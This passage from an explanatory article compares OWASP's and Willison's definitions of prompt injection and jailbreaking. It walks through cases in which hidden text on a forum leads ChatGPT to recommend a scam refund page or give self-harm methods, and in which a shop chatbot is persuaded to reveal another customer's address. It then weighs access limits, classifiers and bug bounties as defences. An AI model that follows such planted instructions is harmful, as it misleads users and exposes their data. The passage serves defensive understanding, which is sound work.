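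OWASP counts jailbreaking as prompt injection. In an early version of its *LLM01* list entry, it wrote that direct prompt injections are "also known as 'jailbreaking'". It later made jailbreaking one form of injection. In the 2026 edition, according to Respan, jailbreaking is a type of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to break its safety rules. Indirect injection is a separate category for content from an outside source that the user neither wrote nor saw.

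OWASP has a good case for grouping jailbreaks with prompt injection, because both exploit a model's inability to reliably tell which text it should obey. Willison's test is also hard to apply to ordinary chatbots. Almost all of them have a system prompt from their developer, so a user's jailbreak is joined to trusted text too. The test then depends on whether the attack targets the application or the model's built-in safety, but a company can put safety rules in either place. When Anthropic fixed some of Claude's replies about self-harm by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai, it put part of the model's safety into the application. A message that overrode that prompt would arguably fit both of Willison's definitions.

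Willison's distinction is more useful for choosing a defence. A manager who reads that a filter "stops prompt injection" might connect a chatbot to the company's files, even though the filter only catches users who ask for forbidden content. FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025) uses OWASP's definition but warns that people too often treat the two terms as interchangeable. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how a discussion among Willison and other specialists changed its author's mind about the distinction.

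### Attacks that cross the line

Some attacks are hard to stop with either content moderation or limits on access. FireTail describes an attacker who posts instructions on a forum for language models to direct users to a malicious website. Suppose a user then asks ChatGPT how to get an airline refund. ChatGPT reads the forum and recommends the attacker's site as the official refund page.

This is both an indirect prompt injection and a scam, but Lockdown Mode has nothing to block, because ChatGPT sends no private data anywhere. The instruction could even come from a cached copy of the forum. If the user enters her card number on the fake page, her own browser sends it, and Lockdown Mode doesn't control her browser.

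Content moderation might not stop it either. A recommendation to use an airline's refund page looks normal, so a classifier would need to know that the page is fake. It would be more useful for ChatGPT to check links against lists of malicious sites and show where a recommendation came from. Companies often find scammers by looking for suspicious behaviour in their accounts, but here the account belongs to the victim. OpenAI could look for an unfamiliar link that suddenly appears in replies to many users, though a legitimate new business might produce the same pattern.

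Other combinations are easier to deal with.

| Attack | Who attacks whom | Would limits on access help? | Would a content classifier help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes a chatbot recommend a scam site | A third party attacks the user | Not if the chatbot may still read the page | Only if the reply or the link is recognisably fraudulent |
| Hidden text makes a chatbot give a method of self-harm | A third party attacks the user | Not if the chatbot may still read the page | Yes, because the reply itself breaks the rules |
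| A customer persuades a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address | The user attacks another customer | Yes, if the chatbot can open only the records of the person it is talking to | Rarely, because an address is ordinary text |

In the self-harm case, a classifier that reads the chatbot's answer, as Constitutional Classifiers do, can block the answer without knowing who wrote the instruction. The shop's case is data theft with no third party, so a company that relied on spotting hidden instructions would miss it.

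The bug bounties also may not cover the scam recommendation, even though it could harm a user as much as the theft of a file. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays for reports of phishing attacks that insert web code into a Google-branded site, if the code persists, affects other users and appears without a warning that users wrote the content. A bad recommendation in one person's chat would probably not qualify. OpenAI's programme requires a harmful action or a leak, and it is unclear whether giving a user a misleading link counts as an action. OpenAI might still consider the attack case by case, since it makes exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.
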